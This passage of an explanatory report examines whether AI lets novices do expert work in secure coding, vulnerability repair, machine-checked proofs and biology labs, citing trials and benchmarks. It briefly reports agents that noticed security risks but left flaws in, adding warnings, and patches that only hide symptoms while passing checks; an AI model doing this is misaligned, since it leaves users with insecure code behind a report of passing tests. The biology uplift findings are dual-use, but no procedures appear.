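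In about a fifth of the runs where a flaw came back, the agent had recognised the risk and left the flaw in anyway. It often wrote a warning or comment instead of fixing it. A careful user could catch some of these flaws by reading the warnings, then tell the agent to fix them.

More specific security advice can break the program. When Zhao and colleagues had the agent list likely weaknesses before it started, the share of secure working solutions rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share that worked at all fell from 57% to 50%. In an example from Al Mamun and Uddin, the code had to store a browser's preferred languages. One model blocked an attack by accepting only a single language, so the code also rejected ordinary users who listed two.

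*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes a similar trade-off on *BaxBench* (2025), a set of tasks in which models write the server side of web applications. With written security requirements, 86% of the working solutions withstood every attack, compared with 65% without them. But the number of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28.

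A second agent could review the first one's work. In Wu and colleagues' test, at least one of the six models produced a secure working solution for 44% of the tasks. A reviewer that always picked the best of the six solutions would therefore beat any single model, but for the other 56% of tasks it would have to write a secure working solution itself.

Training may help more, and would require nothing from the user. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared a stronger and a weaker model on tasks where both wrote working code. The weaker model's code was less secure, and it was less than half as likely to plan and test for security risks that the task didn't mention. When the researchers trained it to do this, its score for secure working code on BaxBench rose by 6.9 percentage points.

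### Professionals make the same mistakes

A beginner with an agent may not be much worse off than many professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional Java developers two tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without AI. The developers were told that their code would be assessed for security as well as function.

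The easier task was to set up an encrypted connection, and everyone wrote working code for it. Developers with Copilot took 14 minutes on average, and those without it took 26. The harder task was to write a program that gets a user's permission to read their Gmail account. Of the 22 developers with Copilot, 20 succeeded, compared with 10 of the 22 without it.

None of the code was fully secure, with or without AI, and few of the developers realised this. Only two deliberately raised security with Copilot. Mousavi and colleagues later asked Copilot for a security review at the end of the saved conversations. It corrected 13 of 14 uses of an outdated encryption setting, but only 42% of the programs that failed to check which server they had reached. It missed three of the main problems in the Gmail task altogether. Copilot was running on GPT-4o, which is now very old, so a current agent might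 do much better.

These developers needed specialist knowledge of encryption and login systems. The clinic in the earlier example mostly needs to tell the agent that patients must never see each other's records, which its manager knows better than any programmer. The manager can also create two test patient accounts and try to open one patient's record from the other's account. But someone has to think of this test, and it wouldn't reveal a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the server.

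### The DARPA contest

People without security training will also need ways to repair the flaws that remain. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in language model credits. A patch earned three times as many points as an input that demonstrated a flaw.

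The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities in real open-source programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 and patched 43, or 80% of those they found. Patches took 45 minutes on average. A competition task cost about $152, which presumably excludes the two years experts spent building the systems.

The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C, CyberScoop reported. Results on the planted flaws may therefore overstate how well the systems repair real ones, at least in C.

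DARPA then offered $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important software. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They were releasing their systems as open source, and the systems are much cheaper to run than leading commercial models.

Few operators of critical infrastructure have adopted these systems. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. Some operators didn't understand how the system would work in their setting, while others were interested but couldn't get permission. In the biggest success so far, a project by runner-up Trail of Bits and the US health department has fixed many flaws in medical devices.

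### From contest to product

Help Net Security reports that Google's repair agent, CodeMender, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, including some projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. CyberScoop's *Anthropic* reports that by May 2026, Anthropic's tool, Claude Security, had helped to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using a public model, Opus 4.7.

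Open-source maintainers have been much slower to patch the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. One likely reason is that Claude Security's customers are companies that can change their own code without waiting for a volunteer. But Google's and Anthropic's totals both count patches and don't show how many were correct. Google's total also leaves out fixes that maintainers turned down.

### How an agent makes and checks a patch

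The photo viewer that trusts the width stated in an image file shows how this works:

1. The agent reproduces the flaw by making a photo with a false width that crashes the viewer.
2. It traces the crash to the missing check and changes the code.
3. It rebuilds the viewer and opens the same photo, which should no longer cause a crash.
4. It reruns the project's tests to make sure that ordinary photos still open.
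5. It tries to break the viewer again, for example by using a fuzzer to produce thousands of variations on the photo.

An agent can also test a patch by removing it and checking whether the crash returns. If it does, the patch had been preventing it. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system that patched 23 flaws, and every patch passed this test. However, the agent reported its own results, and only 11 of the flaws came from an independent project.

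Researchers call a patch "plausible" if the program still builds, the attack no longer works and the program otherwise behaves as before. *PatchIsland* (2026) warns that such a patch may only hide the symptom, for instance by removing an important function. Suppose the viewer uses the false width both to show the photo and to make a thumbnail. Patching only the display code stops the crash. If the fuzzer never triggers the thumbnail code, the patch passes every check, but an attacker can still exploit the bug there.

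As *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains, an expert can usually tell whether a patch fixes the underlying cause, but doing this for every flaw takes too long. DARPA's organisers partly solved this by testing each patch against the attacks that all seven teams had found, so a patch that blocked only its own team's attack could fail.

### How many plausible patches are wrong

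The best figures are for patches to ordinary bugs, and security patches may differ. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a check of 877 patches, written by three AI systems, that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. When researchers ran all of the projects' own tests, 68 patches (8%) failed.

The researchers also generated new inputs to compare each patched program with the version human developers had repaired, and found suspicious differences in 260 patches, 215 of which had passed the full set of tests. They examined 77 suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often because nobody had specified what the program should do with the unusual input.

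If the 77 are typical of the 215, between 15% and 31% of all the patches were wrong, depending on how many of the undecided ones were. A company that accepted such patches without review would have no failed test to identify the wrong ones.

Maintainers also reject patches for reasons such as poor style or a conflict with their plans. Curl's maintainers usually wrote their own fixes for the problems that Anthropic's scanner found. FuzzingBrain, the team that came fourth in DARPA's contest, has since found 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 and have patched 36, though they may not have used the team's repairs. These good results came from specialists, who could presumably answer the maintainers' questions.

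A beginner can watch the doctored photo open safely, but can't easily know about the thumbnail. More tests would help, but they can't cover every possible photo. If the viewer stores a photo's width and height as numbers from 0 to 65,535, there are more than four billion possible combinations, before counting anything else in the file. A mathematical proof can cover all of them if somebody can state exactly what the viewer is supposed to do.

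## Machine-checked proofs without a team of specialists

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do. Another program then checks the proof. Writing such proofs used to take specialists years. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can automate the hardest parts and make verification easier for non-experts. Galois has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells verification, but agents have since written proofs on a scale that no team of people could match. Someone still has to decide what the agents should prove.

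### A proof about a small function

Suppose the photo viewer has room for a certain number of pixels in each row. This function decides how many to draw:

```
usable_width(stated, room):
    if stated <= room, return stated
    otherwise, return room
```

The specification might require the result to be no greater than the room and no greater than the width stated in the file. The proof has two cases. If the stated width fits, the function returns it, so the result equals the stated width and is no greater than the room. If it doesn't fit, the function returns the room, which is smaller than the stated width. There are no other cases, so both requirements hold for every pair of numbers.

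But a function that always returned zero would also satisfy both rules, and the viewer would show a blank photo. The specification needs a third rule requiring the result to equal one of the two inputs.

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a real function much like this one, from a toolkit for cryptographic proofs. An AI system proved two upper limits on the function's result. Both are useful, but they would also hold if the function always returned zero.

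People write these proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, whose core program (the "kernel") checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and that the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

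### Two lines of code a day

The classic example of a verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's argument, says that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about two lines of code per person per working day. At that rate, a 100,000-line photo viewer would take 230 person-years to verify.

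Later tools automated part of the work, but programmers still had to add hints when the tools got stuck. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) says writing these hints requires knowledge of logic that most software developers were never taught.

Proofs also need maintenance. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Quentin Ochem (2026) of AdaCore, which sells verification tools, describes some memory operations he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code hadn't changed, but the proof no longer worked with the latest version of the tool. Ochem says the repair needed only a few days of routine work, but he never had time for it and finally gave the job to an agent.

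### 239 entry points in 123 libraries

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that such work had been impractical for most real projects because it took years of expert effort. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, and RBC-Ukraine reports that a typical proof had about 600,000 lines.

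The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project, so each already had fuzz tests, which are short programs that pass a fuzzer's random input to one part of a library. Claude turned these tests into specifications that cover every input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for 239 entry points, the program will finish normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and the project took a few weeks.

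The proofs are about the compiled program, the instructions that the processor runs. They therefore hold even if the compiler makes a mistake in translating the programmer's code into those instructions.

The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years, RBC-Ukraine reports. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with nearly 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, which a fuzzer would hardly ever try. Others included a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and a mistake that let someone bypass a download limit. Claude repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired code, but those proofs help users only if the maintainers accept the repairs.

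Fuzz tests were a clever way to save expert time. Nobody had to work out what each of the 123 libraries was for, because "it must not crash" is a sensible rule for all of them. But the clinic's web page that showed patients each other's test results would also have passed, because it never crashed. The seL4 team proved that its program did what the designers had specified. That is a much stronger result, so comparing the two projects by number of lines makes little sense.

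The guarantee has other limits. It covers only the chosen entry points, in programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most personal computers and servers have x86 processors instead, and the same library compiled for one of those is a different set of instructions that needs its own proof. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for the programs it could not prove safe. This lets other people continue the work, but it might also give attackers a hint about where to look. (A failed proof doesn't necessarily mean there is a flaw.)

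Specialists led this project and two similar ones that autumn. Anthropic's post has 15 authors, including well-known verification researchers such as Dino Distefano and Nickolai Zeldovich. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 proved the behaviour of a complete x86 program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says the aim was to combine leading models with "expert human guidance". Google DeepMind verified the encryption library of the messaging app Signal, as compiled for the Arm processors in most phones. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that people set the scope and prepared instructions for the agents, which wrote millions of lines of Lean and flagged 1% of the code for people to review.

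Much of this expert work only has to be done once. After someone has described a processor and an operating system in Rocq or Lean, later projects can reuse the description. Theorem's earlier *lf-lean* project showed how much a good set-up can reduce the remaining work. Models translated 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean and proved the translations correct. They did 97% without help. People solved six very hard ones in about two working days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 person-years. Software was able to write all the specifications because each one stated the same thing, that the translation matched the original.

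### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Mathematicians began a joint project in 2024 to rewrite the proof in Lean and expected it to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days in 2026, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents used an internal model roughly as capable as Claude Fable 5.1.

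Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds tools for this kind of work, directed the agents alone. Peng contributed little mathematics during the run. Anthropic describes the mathematical input as occasional high-level instructions, such as to get Mazur's theorem done soon. A project manager might give that instruction after seeing which task was holding up the others. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof that other mathematicians had published, so the difficult ideas had already been written down.

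Peng may not have needed to be an expert in number theory, but knew a great deal about getting agents to write proofs. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together properly. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform Peng and colleagues at Columbia had designed. It keeps a map of which theorems depend on which, so each agent can see what to prove next. It also describes every theorem in ordinary language, so agents can find and reuse each other's work.

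Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a similar division of labour. Its author, a verification expert, found that Claude could do many complex steps alone but needed a "project manager" for the whole job. The author still expected experts to become unnecessary eventually.

Prove2Me is open to anyone, which lowers the barrier for others. Anthropic researchers later used it with three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise another well-known result, Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three prime numbers, in three days. So a project like this no longer needs a large budget. It would be better evidence of what beginners can do if people from outside the field had done it.

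Fermat's theorem is also unusually easy to specify. Anyone who remembers some school algebra can understand the statement, though very few people can follow the proof. For software, the statement to be proved may itself take an expert to understand. Lean's main library of mathematics already contained the statement of Fermat's theorem, and a program confirmed that Claude had proved exactly that statement. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. An agent that could add its own axioms could "prove" anything.

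### What the checker cannot judge

In most of the earlier cases, someone with training had to judge the AI's output. A proof checker does this for anyone, with almost no labour. A beginner can use one to check a 600,000-line proof without reading any of it, but still has to know whether the specification is right and how much of the program it covers.

The compression library lean-zip shows how easy it is to misjudge this. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct without human help. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the same data. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes having a Claude agent attack the library. Kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up when it learned that the code was verified.

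The agent ran the library more than 105 million times with a fuzzer and found no memory errors in the library's own code. This is an excellent result, because ordinary compression software has had such errors for decades. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

- The part of lean-zip that opens ZIP files trusted the size stated in the file. A 156-byte file could claim to contain several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program crashed when it tried to set aside that much memory. The agents who wrote the library had proved nothing about this part.
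- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, adds 24 bytes to the amount of memory a program requests. If the request is the largest number the computer can hold, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then sets aside 23 bytes and may write far more than that into them.

Neither bug contradicts the theorem. The crash came from trusting a number in a file, the same mistake that caused the flaw in the photo viewer. Somebody who only knew that lean-zip was "verified" would have had no reason to expect it. But a beginner could ask an agent to run a fuzzer overnight, so ordinary testing is a sensible way to look for bugs that a proof doesn't cover.

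Experts also get specifications wrong. Cryspen sells verified cryptographic software, including an implementation of ML-KEM, a US standard for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Symbolic Software (2026) found that Cryspen's formal specification computed a different function from the standard, so a complete proof would have shown that the code did the wrong thing. The project had also told its tool to accept that part of the code without proof, while its documentation listed the part as verified. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had written the specification, and the mistake had been there since August 2024. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) stresses the need to be precise about what verified code guarantees and says Cryspen has started to revise its documentation.

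The specification can also differ from the program people run. Anthropic's FlashProve, a system for proving which AI model produced a reply, exists as a paper, a description in Lean and working code. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic won't promise that all three agree, so somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and code by hand.

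Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the cases support their conclusion. In their paper with Conejero a few months earlier, people also still had to do some of the harder proofs. Agents have since taken over much of that work.

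Agents can draft specifications too, as they did for Signal. A beginner could ask an agent to explain a specification in plain language and to look for useless programs that would satisfy it, like the function that always returns zero. This would probably catch some mistakes, but nobody seems to have tested how well beginners can judge a specification with that help.

### Telling the model which rule to check

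A formal specification can help find bugs even without a proof. Category Labs, which builds a blockchain called Monad, gave Claude Opus 4.8 some code with a known bug and a document describing the design. Opus missed the bug in repeated trials. The researchers then gave it a formal specification of the faulty function and asked for a detailed proof sketch, but the sketch it wrote was false. When they asked it to look for a case where the function violated the specification, it found the bug.

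This was only one bug, but it suggests that how people ask still matters. Category Labs also says that agents sometimes spend days trying to prove a false statement, then find a counterexample immediately when someone asks for one. A beginner might not think to ask for a counterexample.

In December 2026, Anthropic published a larger test on logic bugs, which break a rule that the program is supposed to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the set-up. The researchers chose 21 known bugs in four projects that handle databases, images and compressed data, and gave the model the code from before each repair. For each bug, the model had three attempts in which it had to work out which rule the code might break, and three in which the researchers told it the rule. The researchers counted a bug as found if the model produced an input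 that gave different results before and after the repair.

| Method, using Claude Mythos 5 | Found without the rule | Found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| Model tries to argue informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution (a tool analyses many inputs at once) | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing guided by the model | 0 | 1 |

Mythos 5 was almost perfect once it was told what to look for. It lacked information about what the program was supposed to do, and supplying this nearly doubled the number of bugs it found by reviewing code.

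The test probably exaggerates how much an expert would add in practice. The researchers already knew about each bug, so they could give the model the exact rule that the code broke. An expert searching for unknown bugs would have to guess which of perhaps hundreds of rules to mention. But an agent could check a long list of rules one at a time, so an expert who wrote a good list might still help a lot.

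Newer models need the hint less. Without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, because the newest models could recall most of the bugs that had been public since 2024 or earlier. Mythos 5.2 found ten of the 12 bugs that at least one model recognised when asked about them, and five of the nine that no model recognised. It still did much better on those nine than Opus 4.5, which found one.

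The models also found 316 bugs that the researchers weren't looking for, 127 of which were apparently new to the maintainers. In a separate search, Anthropic found more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether certain programs are safe to run. That checker is much more complicated than a proof assistant's kernel, and its bugs are a good reason to keep proof assistants' kernels small.

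Expert knowledge of common flaws is therefore losing value faster than knowledge of what a particular program should do. A model can learn from public code that decompressing a file should return the original, but not whether a nurse at one clinic may open the records of patients on another ward. The clinic's manager could tell an agent, which could turn the answer into a formal rule. The manager would then have to notice if the rule covered doctors but left out nurses.

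## Novices and AI in the biology laboratory

In a biology laboratory, somebody has to handle the materials, and a mistake may not show up for days, whereas a proof assistant can check an agent's work almost at once. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which tests AI models. A non-profit called Active Site ran a randomised trial to find out whether novices could turn such answers into laboratory work.

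### Eight weeks with a chatbot or the internet

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

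The participants attempted five tasks. Three of them (growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus) modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers chose a virus that can't reproduce by itself, which makes it safer to study. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and left them to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from. The models ran without the filters that normally block risky biology questions.

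The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The P-value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
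|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The strongest sign of a benefit was in the cell-growing task, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but with several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one significant result by chance would not be very surprising.

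Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because a group that starts a task in larger numbers will tend to stay ahead at each later step. It does suggest that AI helped people get started, as chatbots did in RAND's trial of novices attempting cyberattacks. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

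Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

### How large a benefit the trial could have missed

Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, so one or two individuals can change the result. If two more people with AI had finished, that group would have led six to five.

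The organisers had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Outside forecasters predicted lower rates but still expected AI to more than double success, from 12% to 27%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

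Hong and colleagues later calculated what benefit the trial could detect given how few people finished. They expressed the benefit as an odds ratio, which the table converts into success rates using the internet group's 6.6% completion rate as the baseline.

| True effect of AI on the odds of finishing | Success rate with AI | Chance that the trial would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 12.3% | 36% |
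| Tripled | 17.4% | 73% |

The trial would therefore probably have missed a near doubling of the success rate. It is decent evidence against the huge gains some people feared, at least with the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a benefit that would matter if many people tried.

### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

A common explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Making of a Biosafety Officer* credits the term to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they balance, and a beginner who reads a perfect explanation will still fall off.

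In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, even though the design was public. They needed contact with someone who had built one, and a go-between who only knew about the laser was not enough. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about laboratory work but has never done any, so it seems rather like Collins's go-between.

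Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from working beside a mentor, and that they include muscle memory and a feel for delicate procedures that no text contains. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* similarly says that a textbook alone can't teach someone to work out why an experiment failed and how to fix the next one, though it adds that language models are helping with this. If Olvera is right, better AI models will keep scoring higher on written tests without making novices much more capable at the bench.

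Collins later separated kinds of tacit knowledge that the argument tends to treat as one. Some is physical, like balancing on a bicycle. But some goes unsaid only because experts don't realise that a beginner needs to hear it, and a model might be able to put it into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) makes a strong claim of this kind, but about tutoring, which doesn't require manual skill. Inexperienced tutors responded to students' mistakes with the help of expert know-how that models had put into words.

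Revill and Jefferson argued that information technology had weakened parts of the tacit knowledge barrier before chatbots existed. The popularity of YouTube in the trial fits this argument, since a video can show what healthy cells look like. People were supposed to learn to grow cells from a mentor, yet 55% of novices managed it with only the internet. AI seemed to help least with assembling DNA, much of which is planning on a computer.

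### Wrong advice

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines where participants with AI went wrong in the trial. The team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on DNA assembly, for which each participant had to choose a suitable method and the right pieces from a set of 17 before starting the physical work.

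In the original analysis, the planning looked easy. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 56 asked for the right pieces, but only 12 of those 56 made the correct DNA. The other 44 seemed to know what to do but lack the skill to do it.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. The notebooks showed what each person used in their last attempt:

| Stage | People |
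|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Made the correct DNA | 12 |

Of the 48 people who failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however well they carried it out. Of all the people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded.

In the transcripts, the models often gave incorrect advice, which may explain why so many plans were bad. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants could send their DNA for sequencing and get the results within 24 hours. They could tell from the results that something was wrong, but not whether the plan or their handling was to blame. An agent attacking a computer gets much quicker and clearer feedback.

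Rodriguez and colleagues then looked at how newer models handled the same kind of question. The 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes, and they answered badly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter more to novices, who often don't know which details to include.

This weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation but doesn't refute it. If the models had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have made the correct DNA, compared with 18% of the internet group. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. And 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, perhaps because they lacked the skills Olvera describes, got other bad advice, or ran out of time.

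Better plans for assembling DNA would also not have solved the next problem, which was producing the virus. Only about 14 people in the AI group did this, using DNA that the organisers supplied. Even if everyone in the group had assembled their own DNA perfectly, no more than 18% would have completed all three core tasks, unless the time saved had helped more of them produce the virus.

No new novices took part in the reanalysis, so it shows that the advice has improved but not how much better people would do with it. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) has the same limitation. It uses a simulator to check models' plans for assembling DNA, and warns that its scores don't measure whether experiments go better at the bench. Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would answer the question much more directly, preferably with more people or easier tasks so that more than a handful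 finish.

### Novices who only had to answer questions

Novices gained far more from AI when they could do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants worked on difficult problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some problems were multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, and others required programming. Participants with AI could consult several models from about the same period as the Active Site trial.

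Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it. That figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or somewhat more than threefold. Experts without AI had answered four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. These are some of the scores:

| Set of questions | Novices with AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
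| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Novices without AI 5.1%, experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Novices without AI 10.4%, experts 31.0%, models alone 41.1% on average |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%, models alone 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | Models alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | Best model alone 21.1% |

On the molecular biology questions, novices who consulted the models got about half as many right as the models did alone. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so many lost marks by using their own judgement. But participants in the laboratory trial needed better judgement to reject bad plans, and a beginner has little way of knowing when to defer to the models.

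Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, was the main exception. Novices with AI beat even the best model, which might mean that people add something on open-ended problems. But the result is weak evidence of that, because a few participants found the exact questions online, which led Zhang and colleagues to stop collecting answers early. On another set, a long virology design problem, AI made no clear difference. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, so a model had less to contribute.

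The comparison with experts also needs care, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask colleagues, as they might at work. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered most of the written questions, and they took turns working with and without AI. But these problems probably don't explain the gap between novices with and without AI, because it is so large.

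Models alone have since improved a great deal. According to Hindustan Times, by May 2026 the latest ones scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about as well as teams of the best human virologists. A novice who copied their answers would score twice as high as the novices in the study did. This is automation, and it works here because the task requires only an answer.

### Ten employees at Los Alamos

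*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of a simpler task at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, which took about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet.

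On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, four successes would split at least this far in favour of the AI group about 26% of the time. Experts helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden part of the difference between the groups. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the group without AI, although one success on each attempt would add up to two.

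The observations are more useful than the counts. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down. Both faults are in explicit instructions, so better models could fix them even if the problem of tacit knowledge remains unsolved.

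### A laboratory that does the handling itself

Another approach is to have machines do the manual work instead of training people to do it. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory run by AI agents, and described it as a service for non-specialists. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* that a user types a request in ordinary language. Some agents search the scientific literature, draft a procedure and check which chemicals are in stock. Others write the code that controls the robotic arms and instruments, run the experiment and check the results. If the results are poor, the agents propose a change and try again.

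The agents can catch mistakes that a tired beginner might miss. In one test, an agent's code left out a step, which would have made the machines process empty containers. The agent noticed and corrected the error, and the experiment's results matched those of people doing the same work by hand. In another test, the agents adjusted a method for making DNA until it worked about as well as the best version that human scientists had reported. They also ran similar procedures at the same time, which cut one search from 24 hours to less than seven.

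The team published its results in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. In the largest demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital data in DNA and read it back without error, using 11,382 machine operations. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) points out that people still have to restock chemicals and maintain the equipment. The system also works only for particular kinds of experiment, in a laboratory that somebody has prepared. The tests measured how well the system worked but didn't compare novices and experts as users, so the claim that it serves non-specialists is plausible but unproven.

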